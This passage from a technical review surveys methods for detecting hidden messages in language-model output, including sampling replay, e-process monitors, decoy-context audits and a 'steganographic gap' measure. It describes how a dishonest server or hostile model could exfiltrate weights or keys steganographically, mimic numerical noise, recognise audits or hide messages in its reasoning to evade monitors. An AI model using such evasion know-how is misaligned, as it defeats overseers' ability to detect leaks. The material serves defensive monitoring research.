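The value of σ determines how large a loss the overseer tolerates. With σ = 1 and a threshold of −5, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues take from Rinberg's paper, a token fails only if it lost by about 3.5 or more, so all four days would pass. With σ = 0.1 and the same threshold, only Thursday would pass.

For samplers that use the line from 0 to 1, the score depends on how close the random number came to the emitted token's stretch. Suppose the number is 0.495, Monday's stretch ends and Tuesday's begins at 0.5, and noise typically moves that boundary by 0.01. Monday is the prescribed token, but Tuesday still has a likelihood of 31 per cent. If the number is 0.25, Tuesday's likelihood is practically zero.

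To test how sensitive Token-DiFR's scores are, Karvonen and colleagues generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations for three models. When the overseer's hardware and software matched the server's, they could detect even small faults, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, from a few thousand tokens. Faults were harder to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. When the researchers accepted several types of hardware as honest, the average gap no longer revealed the wrong temperature, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps did.

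### How much a dishonest sampler can still send

Rinberg and colleagues measure what remains of the hidden capacity by counting how many tokens the overseer would accept at each position, rather than by simulating particular attacks. A server that chooses among n acceptable tokens can send at most log₂ n bits with its choice, whatever code it uses, so it can send nothing when only one token is acceptable. Adding these logarithms over a response gives an upper limit on its hidden capacity, including for attacks that nobody has thought of.

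They applied this to four models, with 500 prompts from real chat conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. The likelihood score alone was poorly calibrated. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1 per cent of honestly sampled tokens received the worst possible score. They therefore added a second test, the token's rank in the model's raw scores before any noise is added. If a token with a poor likelihood still ranks in, say, the top 8, they class it as suspicious and allow it log₂ 8 = 3 bits in the calculation. If it ranks lower, they class it as dangerous and allow it about 16 bits, as many as a free choice from the entire vocabulary.

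This rule left less than 0.5 per cent of the capacity on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Rinberg and colleagues describe as a slowdown of more than 200 times. In their example, a server holds a one-terabyte model and sends out about a terabyte of data a day. An intruder could copy the model in a day without the rule, but would need over 200 days with it.

The factor of 200 appears to start from 16 bits per token, the capacity when the choice of token is completely free. An intruder who used all of that capacity would produce gibberish, which a simple filter for improbable text would catch. If he wanted his text to look normal, he could send only as much information as the text's entropy, perhaps 1 bit per token. Replaying the sampling cuts the 16 bits to half a per cent, or 0.08 bits, so it would slow this more careful intruder by a factor of about 12. But 0.08 bits is an upper limit, and Rinberg and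 colleagues expect real attacks to achieve much less.

The false-positive rate required for this result is also unclear. The abstract of Rinberg's paper gives it as below 10⁻², or one token in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. A 500-token response would contain five false alarms at the first rate, while the second would produce one false alarm every twenty responses. A plot of the same trade-off has its axis in per cent, which suggests that the lower rate is right but doesn't confirm it. If it is right, it is based on few cases, since 500 responses of at most 500 tokens would contain only about 25 false alarms.

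Rinberg and colleagues also prove limits for a simplified overseer. In their experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens were branching points, where numerical noise leaves the next token undetermined. They therefore assume that a fraction p of positions have q permitted tokens each and the rest have one. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, a typical response of 1,000 tokens has 20 free choices between two tokens, which can carry 20 bits.

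A clever server might do better by looking for responses with more branching points than usual, since each free choice changes the text that follows. The theorem allows for this with a small extra term δ. If the receiver doesn't have the seed, the server can send at most

(p + δ) · log₂ q bits per token

apart from a failure probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of the response. The inequality used in the proof shows how large δ has to be. For 1,000 tokens, the chance that a given response has at least 40 branching points instead of 20 is no more than about 1 in 2,800. For 60 or more, it is at most 1 in 400 billion. A server that could try thousands of responses to every prompt might therefore double its capacity, but it could hardly triple it.

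The theorem needs a limit on how many responses the server can try, which an overseer could enforce by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed. The random numbers for each token must also depend on the text before it, so that the server can't work them all out in advance. The most doubtful assumption is that branching points occur independently and at a fixed rate. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with unusually many branching points.

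Another theorem in the paper makes stricter assumptions and should give a tighter limit, but the formula in the March 2026 version doesn't. With q = 2 it reduces to 1 − h(1 − p), where h is the entropy of a biased coin, and p = 0.02 gives 0.86 bits per token. This is the capacity of a channel that reverses 98 per cent of its bits, which is high because the receiver can reverse every bit and be left with only 2 per cent errors. In the proof, however, the seed determines 98 per cent of the tokens. To a receiver without the seed, these look like coin flips, and half of them are correct by chance. The error rate is then 49 per cent, which would give a capacity of about 0.0003 bits per token. Until the formula is corrected, (p + δ) · log₂ q is safer to use.

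The noise may be worse outside the laboratory. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and combined the responses into a tree. About 5 per cent of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2 per cent for a Llama model on their own machine. Many companies speed up their servers with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Neither Rinberg's nor Karvonen's group tested speculative decoding, and some versions of it could leave a dishonest sampler more choice.

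### Evidence from many responses

An intruder can keep each deviation below any threshold for single tokens and repeat it thousands of times. An overseer can add up the evidence, but if he checks the total after every response until it seems high, chance will eventually produce a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solve this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the overseer can check as often as he likes.

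For each response, their monitor records whether it contains a mismatch at a position where the winning token was clearly ahead of the runner-up. Numerical noise rarely changes the winner at such positions. On honest servers, between 10 and 40 per cent of tokens mismatched where the top two were closest, but fewer than 0.1 per cent did where the lead was largest. The monitor uses seven definitions of "clearly ahead", from any lead at all to a very large one. For each definition, the normal rate of responses with such a mismatch comes from 125 honest responses.

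Suppose honest responses trigger one of these events at most 10 per cent of the time. The monitor keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 5.5 when a response triggers the event and by 0.5 when it doesn't. Even at the 10 per cent limit, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow on honest traffic. By Ville's inequality, the chance that honest traffic ever pushes the score to 200 is at most 1 in 200, however many responses the monitor checks. But if a dishonest sampler raises the frequency of the event to 60 per cent, the score typically passes 200 after about seven responses.

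The real monitor adjusts its bets according to earlier responses, averages the evidence from all seven events, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. Together with an allowance for calibration errors, this threshold keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. The guarantee holds only if the server was clean during calibration and the prompts, model, hardware and software still resemble those of that period, so a change in what customers ask about could break it.

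Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two kinds of intruder. The first doesn't know the seed, so he can't tell which token it prescribes, and many of his mismatches occur where the prescribed token was far ahead of the one he chose. The monitor caught him on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, although he sent only 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

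The other intruder knows the seed and departs from the prescribed token only when the second choice scored almost as high. His mismatches look like numerical noise, so whether the monitor catches him depends on how much noise the model produces without tampering. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught him at 0.026 bits per token, but it took a median of 85 responses, in which he could have sent roughly 1,000 bits. On the noisier Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught him within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token. He could have sent about 2,100 bits in that time, enough for sixteen 128-bit encryption keys. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take more than 250 trillion tokens, so replay protects large secrets much better than small ones, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge.

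Each model answered only 250 test prompts, and the researchers drew 1,000 sequences from those same responses, so a detection rate of 100 per cent is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 separate trials. The server also handled only one request at a time, which removes a major source of numerical noise.

They also tried the classification from Rinberg's paper, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in at least 98 per cent of honest sequences and never caught the intruder without the seed, because his tokens ranked too high to count as dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how to combine tokens. With over 50,000 tokens in a sequence, even one false positive in 10,000 tokens makes a false alarm almost certain. The result for Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4 per cent, implies that about four of its 250 honest responses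 contained a dangerous token. If each contained only one, that is roughly one token in 13,000, close to the lower of the two false-positive rates in Rinberg's paper.

### Exact replay

An intruder who knows the seed avoids detection by making its token choices look like the effect of numerical noise. If the overseer could reproduce that noise exactly, only one token would be permitted at each position, and a dishonest sampler could hide log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

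Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that replaying the sampling is realistic because most of the numerical noise isn't random. He ran unmodified versions of two common serving programs on various Nvidia processors and compared the results bit by bit. Repeated runs gave identical results when the type of processor, software, model weights and division of work among processors were the same. The number of requests in a batch could change the rounding, but the content of the other requests never did.

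The only real source of randomness he found was atomic addition, an instruction that lets several parts of the processor add to the same total in whatever order they finish. It occurred only in some programs for models with compressed integer weights, and switching to a different program for the same model removed the randomness.

An operator would therefore need to record the hardware and software configuration, plus one extra number at each step for the batch size. The overseer doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia processor on an ordinary CPU. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Rounding then becomes useful to the overseer, because if the hardware, software or batch size reported for a server is false, the server will usually produce the wrong bits.

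The program so far covers only Nvidia hardware and models without mixture-of-experts layers, which most of the largest models have. Cankaya expects the method to extend to mixture-of-experts models, and his repeated runs of several of them matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues are less optimistic about exact checks in general, because real deployments mix processors and software, and customers may want to compare different companies. An AI company can check its own servers more easily because it can record whatever it wants.

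Exact replay may also leave a small gap if the intruder controls how the server groups requests. He could choose a batch size that tips a near-tie the way he wants, then report that size truthfully. The company could prevent this by using software whose results don't depend on the batch size. Such software used to slow servers down by about 20 per cent, but DeepSeek claims its recent version has very little overhead.

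### A model that leaks by design

All of these limits apply to a dishonest sampler running an honest model. If the model is dishonest and the sampler is honest, the replay check finds no mismatches beyond the usual noise. Suppose a password in the prompt makes the model raise Monday's probability from 0.50 to 0.65. The overseer's copy gets the same prompt, so it also raises the probability to 0.65. If this makes Monday the prescribed token, the gap is zero and the score is −0.69, the best possible.

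More accurate replay doesn't help detect a dishonest model, because the e-process counts mismatches and such a model produces no extra ones. Exact replay would only confirm that the server ran the model correctly. Even a model that sent the full 1.75 bits with each choice of day would pass every test described here.

If a model shifts its probabilities to send a message, the overseer could catch it by replaying the sampling with an honest copy of the model. Token-DiFR can detect within 300 tokens that a server is running a compressed version of a model, so it would probably detect a model that shifts its probabilities often. But when the overseer suspects the model itself, he has no honest copy. He could use an earlier version, but its probabilities would also differ for innocent reasons, such as further training, and he couldn't tell the cause from the mismatch alone.

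Replay is still useful against a dishonest model. The KL bound on hidden capacity assumes that the sampler drew each token fairly from the model's distribution, and an overseer can test that assumption by replaying the sampling.

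## The case for comparing the model's probabilities across altered contexts

A replay check misses a model that hides a password by shifting its own probabilities, but the overseer can expose the shift by running the same model with a different password. If the probability of the model writing "Monday" falls from 0.65 to 0.50 when only the password has changed, the password influenced the choice of day. The overseer is comparing the model with itself, so he doesn't need an honest model for comparison.

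### The audit, step by step

1. The overseer picks a logged response at random and marks the suspected payload in its context.
2. He draws one or more decoys of the same form. For a 12-character password these are other 12-character passwords, and for a customer's name they are other names.
3. He builds a counterfactual context for each decoy. The decoy replaces the payload wherever it occurs, and everything else stays the same, including the finished response.
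4. He runs the model over the real context and over each counterfactual one. Each run is a prefill and gives the next-token distribution at every position of the response.
5. He applies the sampler's temperature and truncation to these distributions, and measures at each position how far the real one lies from the one computed with the decoy.
6. He adds up the distances and compares the total with what is normal for such requests.

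The total is not zero even for normal text. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless outputs carry some information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it.

As in a replay check, the model generates no new text, because fresh responses would soon diverge. With the text held fixed, only the payload can cause a difference between the distributions. The chain rule for KL divergence also requires fixed text.

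Comparing fresh responses can still reveal large effects. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether hints about a user's race, gender or age change the films a model recommends. For each of nine groups, they used 50 pairs of dialogues that differed only in the hints, and asked five models for five films after each dialogue. They compared the films' plot summaries and had GPT-4o label films that fitted a stereotype. A human annotator agreed with about 80 per cent of the labels. These measures can detect a change of theme, but they could miss a hidden message that consists of choices between equally suitable words.

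### Measuring the distance between two distributions

KL divergence is the natural choice for an overseer who wants a result in bits, because it appears in the bound on hidden capacity. Two other measures are also useful. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · sum over all tokens of |P(token) − Q(token)|

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, R = ½(P + Q):

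JS(P, Q) = ½ · D(P ‖ R) + ½ · D(Q ‖ R)

The table gives all three for several shifts in Monday's probability, with the other days sharing the rest in fixed proportions.

| Monday's probability with the real payload and with the decoy | KL divergence, real from decoy (bits) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.0072 |
| 0.65 and 0.50 | 0.066 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
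| 1 and 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

If the real payload and the decoy are equally likely, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is exactly the information that the next token gives a receiver without the random numbers about which of the two was in the context. Total variation is more useful if the receiver may have those numbers. With the Gumbel-max trick, a total variation of 0.05 means that replacing the payload with the decoy changes the token in at most about 10 per cent of draws.

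The infinite value in the table occurs often in practice because of top-p (nucleus) sampling. The sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, sets all others to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. The KL divergence is infinite whenever the second distribution gives zero probability to something possible under the first (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022, *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*).

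A tiny shift in probability can make the KL divergence infinite. Suppose Monday and Tuesday have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 in both contexts. Thursday has 0.126 and Friday 0.124 with the real password, and the decoy swaps these two values. With p = 0.85, the sampler keeps three days, so it drops Friday in the real context and Thursday in the counterfactual one. The KL divergence is then infinite, although only 0.002 of probability moved before truncation. The total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are both about 0.14.

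*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) notes that the divergence of a truncated distribution from the full one is finite, while the reverse divergence is infinite. The overseer could therefore avoid infinite values by comparing the truncated real distribution with the full decoy distribution. But even a model that ignores the payload would then show a divergence of up to 0.15 bits per token at p = 0.9, or up to 150 bits over 1,000 tokens.

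Mixing the two decoy distributions works better. If the overseer gives the truncated distribution 99.9 per cent of the weight and the full one 0.1 per cent, a model that ignores the payload shows at most 0.0014 bits per token, and the swap of Thursday and Friday counts as about 1.5 bits. The capacity bound still holds, because it applies to any comparison distribution that doesn't depend on the payload.

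A small shift in the raw probabilities can have a large effect on the output, so the overseer should compare probabilities after applying temperature and truncation, even though comparing the raw ones would be simpler. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) gives the example of two leading tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. A model can make them equal with a divergence of only 0.038 bits, and the slightest further shift then makes the second token the more likely one. At a temperature near zero, the sampler then emits the second token instead of the first. If the model does this for one value of a binary digit and leaves the probabilities unchanged for the other, it sends a full bit at an average raw divergence of 0.019 bits. The change is obvious after the overseer applies the temperature, because a different token then has nearly all the probability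 in each context.

Westphal and colleagues extend the example to 10 bits per token, which is less convincing. They assume that the token that encodes the message is always the second most likely, but 10 bits require 1,024 different choices, and only one of these can be the second most likely.

Some overseers can see only the few most likely tokens at each position. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) computes Jensen–Shannon divergences from such data by merging the two token lists and assigning zero probability to any token missing from one of them. The missing tokens introduce some error, but the result is always finite.

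### From audited responses to a limit on hidden capacity

The KL total can tell the overseer how much a model could be leaking, as well as whether a payload had any influence. Suppose he audits a random sample of responses, with one decoy for each, and chooses the decoys without regard to the real payloads. The model's distribution with any particular decoy can then serve as Q in the golden formula, so the average divergence is at least as large as the mutual information between payload and response. This is true for every decoy, so it is also true on average over random decoys:

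I(M;X) ≤ average over payloads m and decoys d of D(P<sub>m</sub> ‖ P<sub>d</sub>)

The overseer estimates the right-hand side by averaging the summed divergences over the audited responses. If the average over many audits is 3 bits, a receiver without the random numbers learns at most about 3 bits per response on average. If each audit covers 1,000 tokens, this is 0.003 bits per token.

In *CLUB*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) prove the same inequality for decoys drawn from the same distribution as the payloads. They compare the log-probability of each response under its real payload with its average log-probability under independently drawn payloads. Their bound is exact only if the payload has no influence on the response, so any result above zero is an overestimate.

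In the example where Monday's probability is 0.55 or 0.45, a random decoy has the same digit as the real payload half the time. The divergence is zero when the digits match and 0.029 bits when they differ. The average is 0.0145 bits, twice the 0.0072 bits that the receiver can learn. If the model repeats the digit across 1,000 tokens, the estimate rises to 14.5 bits, although the receiver can learn at most one. The overseer can limit this error by capping the estimate at the number of bits in the payload.

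He can also average the response's probability over several decoys before taking the logarithm, which brings the comparison distribution closer to P̄, the average over all payloads. With enough decoys, this would remove the excess in both examples. Cheng and colleagues describe such a bound from earlier work, but warn that it needs many samples and was numerically unstable in their applications.

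The overseer should compute the divergence from the whole distribution at each position. A simpler method uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appeared, adding up log₂ [P<sub>m</sub>(token) / P<sub>d</sub>(token)] along the text. This sum has the same average but is much noisier. If the decoy reverses every digit in the 0.55 and 0.45 example, each token contributes either +0.29 or −0.29 bits. After 100 tokens the sum averages 2.9 bits with a typical error of 2.9 bits, and it is negative about one time in seven. Computed from the full distributions, the divergence is 0.029 bits at every position, so the total is always 2.9 bits.

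Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that the position-by-position estimate never has higher variance than the simple one. It needs no extra runs, because the model computes the full distribution anyway. They compared estimators on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, and the position-by-position estimate was the most stable.

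Numerical noise should matter less here than in a replay check, where it can reverse a near-tie and change the token. Small errors hardly affect the divergence, because it grows with the square of the change in probability. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.001 adds about 0.000003 bits. The overseer also does both runs himself, so he can use the same hardware and batch size for each.

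Rare leaks may not show up in the average. If a model leaks a 128-bit key in one response out of 10,000, an overseer who audits 1,000 random responses has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none, in which case his estimate will be far too low. If he does audit a leaking response, the average rises by only 0.13 bits, but the total for that response stands out. He should therefore look at the largest totals as well as the average.

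The estimate applies only to receivers who don't have the random numbers, and a receiver might obtain those without breaking into anything. According to *Steganography Without Modification* (2026), someone can identify the right seed by testing candidates against a sufficiently long output. An overseer who can't rule out this kind of seed recovery should also report the total variation.

### How decoys can miss

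A decoy exposes a hidden message only if the model would have encoded the decoy differently. If the model encodes a single bit of the password, and both values are equally common, a random decoy has the same bit as the real password half the time. Four independent decoys would therefore all miss the message one time in 16.

Longer messages are much easier to detect. If the model encodes 20 independent bits of the password, a random decoy matches all of them only about once in a million. Encrypting the message doesn't help the model hide it, because a different password produces a different ciphertext. A model that leaks very little in each response is harder to catch. If the overseer suspects this, he can spread his decoys over many responses. If the model leaks one bit in every response, ten decoys on ten different responses expose the leak as reliably as ten on a single response. They also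 sample more of the traffic.

A signal is harder to catch when it reveals a property that divides passwords unevenly. If 90 per cent of passwords contain a digit and the model signals whether the real one does, then when the real one contains a digit, four random decoys will all contain one too 66 per cent of the time, leaving no difference to detect. However, such a signal carries less than half a bit on average.

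The capacity estimate remains valid despite the misses. They pull some totals down to zero, but the decoys that don't match give totals high enough to keep the average above the true capacity. This requires the decoys to be independent of the payload. If an overseer changed only the last four characters of each password and the model encoded the first four, he would find nothing, and his average could be far below the true capacity.

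Decoys that depend on the payload can still be useful for detection. Suppose the payload is a 128-bit key and the model sends the parity of some of its bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. If the overseer flips one bit of the real key at a time, at least one of the 128 decoys will change the parity. With ten random decoys, he would miss the leak about once in a thousand times, because all ten would match the real key's parity. The overseer could use single-bit flips to search for a leak and random decoys to estimate its size.

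The decoy should also resemble the payload in ways unrelated to the message. Removing a password, or replacing it with asterisks, may change the model's probabilities simply because the context looks different. Yan and colleagues faced a similar problem, so they compared each dialogue with a matched neutral one rather than with the bare question. That way, the mere presence of a conversation would not count as an effect of the hints.

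If a payload has several parts, it needs a decoy that covers all of them, because their effects may not simply add up. When Yan and colleagues combined two kinds of hint, such as race and age, the recommendations changed 28 to 38 per cent less than the sum of the separate changes. But changing every part at once can also miss a leak. If a model sends only the parity of two bits, flipping both leaves the parity unchanged, so a test has to flip just one of them to detect the leak.

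A more basic objection to the method is that some payloads have no clean replacement. A password is easy to replace because it has a definite place in the context and any other password would fit there.

### A model that recognises the audit

A model that detects a test can behave well until the test ends, but here the overseer chooses the decoy only after the model has shifted its probabilities and the gateway has logged the sampled tokens. The decoy may be easy to detect, since a response may fit its real context slightly better than the altered one. To pass the audit, though, the model would still have to reproduce the same shifts for a password that is no longer in its context.

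In the counterfactual context, the model could try to read the hidden message from the response, as the receiver does. Suppose it has sent a 128-bit key twice, using 128 tokens for each copy. At each token, it put all its probability on one of two equally natural words. In the counterfactual context, it reaches the first copy without knowing the key, so the best it can do is give each word a probability of 0.50. This adds one bit of divergence per token, or 128 bits for the copy. It can then read the key from the first copy and reproduce its original distributions exactly in the second, which adds no divergence. The total is still 128 bits, which is all the information the response contains.

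The same holds for any strategy the model uses when it recognises a decoy. The resulting distribution depends on the decoy and the preceding text, not on the real payload, so it is a valid Q, and the average divergence can't fall below the information that the responses carry. At most, a model that notices the audit can lower the estimate to that amount.

The model might instead try to suppress its shift when the overseer reruns the real context. A prefill processes the whole text at once, and the model might be able to tell from small numerical differences that the response is already finished. The replay check guards against this. If the model gave Monday a probability of 0.55 while serving and 0.50 during the audit, a random number between the two would select Tuesday in the replay where the log has Monday. That would happen at about 5 per cent of such choices, while benign mismatches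 occur at 2 per cent of tokens or fewer.

A hostile model has one better option: it could make the audit useless by responding to anything that looks like a decoy with wildly different probabilities, whether or not it had hidden a message. The estimated limit would still be correct, but too high to be useful. The overseer would know that the model reacts strangely to altered contexts, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that it leaked anything.

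### The nearest experiment

*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, May 2026) tests a very similar procedure on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model plays two roles, a proposer and a verifier, and each reasons in private before making a public statement. Lorup wanted to know whether the verifier's words depended on the proposer's private reasoning, which would suggest that information had crossed a boundary between the two.

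He replaced the proposer's private reasoning with that from another sample, called a donor, and kept the proposer's public statement and the verifier's words the same. He then measured how much less likely the verifier's words became, averaged over their tokens. He compared a version of the model in which the verifier could read the private reasoning with a masked version in which it could not.

| Test | Verifier can read the private reasoning | Access masked |
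|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences, after removing those in the prompt and public text | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Planted strings repeated by the verifier | 0% | 0% |
| Counterfactual influence | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| Average change in log-probability, in nats per token | 0.068 | 0.022 |

Shared wording was a poor sign of leakage, because two roles that solve the same problem write the same equations. Planting random strings or absurd claims in the private reasoning was no better, because the verifier never repeated them, even when it had access to them. Searching a response for the password would also fail if the model had encoded it, whereas the counterfactual test detects influence that leaves no recognisable words.

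Lorup defines the influence rate as the share of cases in which the real reasoning made the verifier's words more likely than the donor's did. By this definition, 54.4 per cent would be unimpressive, because random differences would favour the real reasoning about half the time. He probably used a stricter threshold, because the rates in the masked pilot are close to those in his later tests, which counted only changes above 0.05 nats per token. The average change, 0.068 nats or about 0.1 bits per token, is easier to interpret. Since the donors were unrelated to the real reasoning, it is roughly a capacity estimate of the kind described above.

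The pilot used only about 100 samples, but Lorup repeated the masked test on three versions of the model with 13,734 comparisons. Replacing the proposer's reasoning had an effect above the threshold in 23.6 to 39.3 per cent of cases, while replacing the verifier's reasoning affected the proposer's next words in 2.3 to 7.0 per cent. The larger effect was surprising because the mask kept the verifier from reading the private reasoning directly. It occurred because the model's internal activations at the public words still depended on the private reasoning before them, and the verifier could use those activations. When Lorup also blocked this route, the real and counterfactual scores were identical in all 13,734 comparisons.

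An audit for hidden messages shares a practical problem with Lorup's work. If a donor is longer or shorter than the text it replaces, every later token moves to a new position, and that alone can change the model's probabilities. Lorup therefore matched the lengths exactly in tokens, which had a modest effect. The rate from verifier to proposer fell from 5.1 to 2.0 per cent, while the reverse rate rose slightly, from 22.2 to 25.3 per cent. He doesn't say whether the donors behind the 54.4 per cent figure had matching lengths. A password audit should still use decoys with the same number of tokens, since this is easy to do.

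Lorup's experiment tests influence between reasoning channels rather than deliberate steganography. Nobody had trained the model to hide anything, and all three versions came from a single line of training. He also scored only the tokens that appeared, which made his individual measurements noisier than they would have been with full distributions.

### Models trained to hide a secret

No one appears to have published a test of decoy contexts on a model that deliberately hides messages, although suitable models exist. Westphal and colleagues trained Llama and Ministral models to take a four-letter secret in the prompt and hide it in the next 32 tokens they generate. Their method turns the secret into 32 bits and divides the vocabulary into two halves. The model learns to choose each token from the half that matches the next bit. The best 8-billion-parameter model got all 32 bits right for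 78 per cent of the test secrets, and the best 70-billion-parameter model did so for 19 per cent.

They argue that comparing probability distributions is the wrong way to detect such models. Any fine-tuning changes a model's distributions, so a difference between the trained model and the original proves little. Their method uses probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the secret from the model's internal activations. On most of the trained models, probes recovered 95 to 100 per cent of the bits correctly from the final layer, compared with about 60 per cent on the original models.

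Their argument applies to comparisons between two models. In a decoy audit, the same model computes both distributions, so fine-tuning unrelated to the secret affects both alike. The audit also needs neither an original model nor knowledge of the code, while the bit-reading probes require the overseer to know how the model assigns tokens to bits. Westphal and colleagues also tried probes that don't require this knowledge. These recovered a trace of the secret more often from the trained models than from the originals, but they still needed training on examples with known secrets.

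A decoy audit should catch these models easily. The simplest version of the scheme encodes each letter as eight bits in ASCII, where the first three bits are the same for every lower-case letter. Replacing a four-letter secret with random lower-case letters would change about 10 of the 32 bits on average, and the replacement would match the secret only once in 456,976 attempts. At each changed bit, a well-trained model would move most of its probability from one half of the vocabulary to the other. A model that had learned to make small, occasional shifts would be harder to catch, because its totals might not stand out from those of an ordinary model that happens to be influenced by the secret.

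## The case that no clean comparison exists

A decoy audit measures how much a payload influences a response, but that influence need not be hidden. Suppose two models summarise loan applications. One writes "The applicant is English" or "The applicant is Welsh". The other never mentions nationality, but puts its headings in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh ones. If both nationalities are equally common, each summary gives a receiver one bit about the applicant. For both models, swapping the nationality in the context moves nearly all the probability at the first token that depends on it, so no measure of distance between the distributions before and after the swap can distinguish the models. A person reading the summaries can distinguish them because only the first model states the nationality openly.

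### No sample of honest reasoning

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar and colleagues (2026) start from a gap in the classical theory. Cachin's definition compares suspicious messages with a distribution of innocent ones. A prison warden can collect innocent letters, but nobody has an innocent sample of a suspect model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The model itself determines what its reasoning normally looks like, and reasoning from humans or other models differs from it for many harmless reasons.

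The problem is worse for agents, which use tools and act over many steps. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) also links detection to the divergence between innocent and coordinated behaviour, but it describes the carrier as an open-ended space of messages, timings and tool actions that a capable model can reshape while running.

Even a perfect sample of innocent text would not settle the matter, because a perfectly secure scheme leaves the distribution of the text unchanged.

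Part of this argument does not apply to the decoy audit, because the audit compares the model with itself. But the overseer still needs something to replace, and needs to know how replacing it should affect an honest response. Sceptics doubt that the overseer usually meets either requirement.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what readers can do with the text. If a text contains hidden content that matters for some task, a reader who can decode it should do better at that task than one who can't. They call the trusted reader, who can't decode it, the sentinel.

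The overseer chooses an auditing task with a description X and a correct answer Y. He gives a reader the suspicious text Z and scores the reader's answer with a function u, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A decoder d is any procedure that turns X and Z into an answer, and V is the set of decoders available to that reader. The best score the reader can achieve is

U<sub>V</sub>(Y | X, Z) = highest average of u(Y, d(X, Z)) over all decoders d in V

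The usable information in the text is the improvement over the best score without it:

I<sub>V</sub> = U<sub>V</sub>(Y | X, Z) − U<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

gap = I<sub>receiver</sub> − I<sub>sentinel</sub>

The normalised gap is the gap divided by I<sub>receiver</sub>. Suppose both readers answer 50 per cent of questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver answers 90 per cent correctly and the sentinel 60 per cent. The text raises the receiver's score by 40 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75.

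Mutual information measures all the information in a text, however hard it is to extract, while usable information includes only what a particular reader can use to improve its score. The classical theory is a special case in which the task is to distinguish texts with hidden messages from innocent ones. If the receiver always knows which is which and the sentinel can run any statistical test, the normalised gap is 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of text. The gap reaches its maximum of 1 when the scheme is perfectly secure.

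If a message is hidden in a model's chain of thought, the model is both sender and receiver, because it writes the reasoning and then uses it. Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that they had made encode their own reasoning, and on models whose reasoning the researchers had encoded afterwards.

| Encoding | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same model as the receiver | 0 |
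| Every word in Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet | Same model as the receiver | 1 |
| Two codewords for heads and tails | Model without codewords | 0.70 |
| Four codewords for heads and tails | Model without codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords for heads and tails | Model trained on two of them | 0.29 |
| Letter-pair cipher, 6,000 training examples | GPT-4.1 | 0.20 |
| Letter-pair cipher, 6,000 training examples | GPT-5 | 1.00 |

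In the codeword tests, a small model tracked a series of coin flips and wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. In the cipher tests, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote a program with a backdoor, and the sentinel had to use the enciphered reasoning to find the secret input that triggers the backdoor.

GPT-5's value of 1.00 is misleading because GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when it received enciphered text. The definition is based on the best that any available decoder can do, but the experiment measured what the model did when prompted. If a sentinel does not attempt to decode the text, the gap looks larger than it is.

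The result also depends heavily on the task. For mathematical problems, Rot13 produced a gap of at most 0.15, even with every word encoded, when the researchers left the numbers as digits, because the sentinel could follow the sums. The gap rose sharply when they asked whether the reasoning contained a planted remark about being evaluated.

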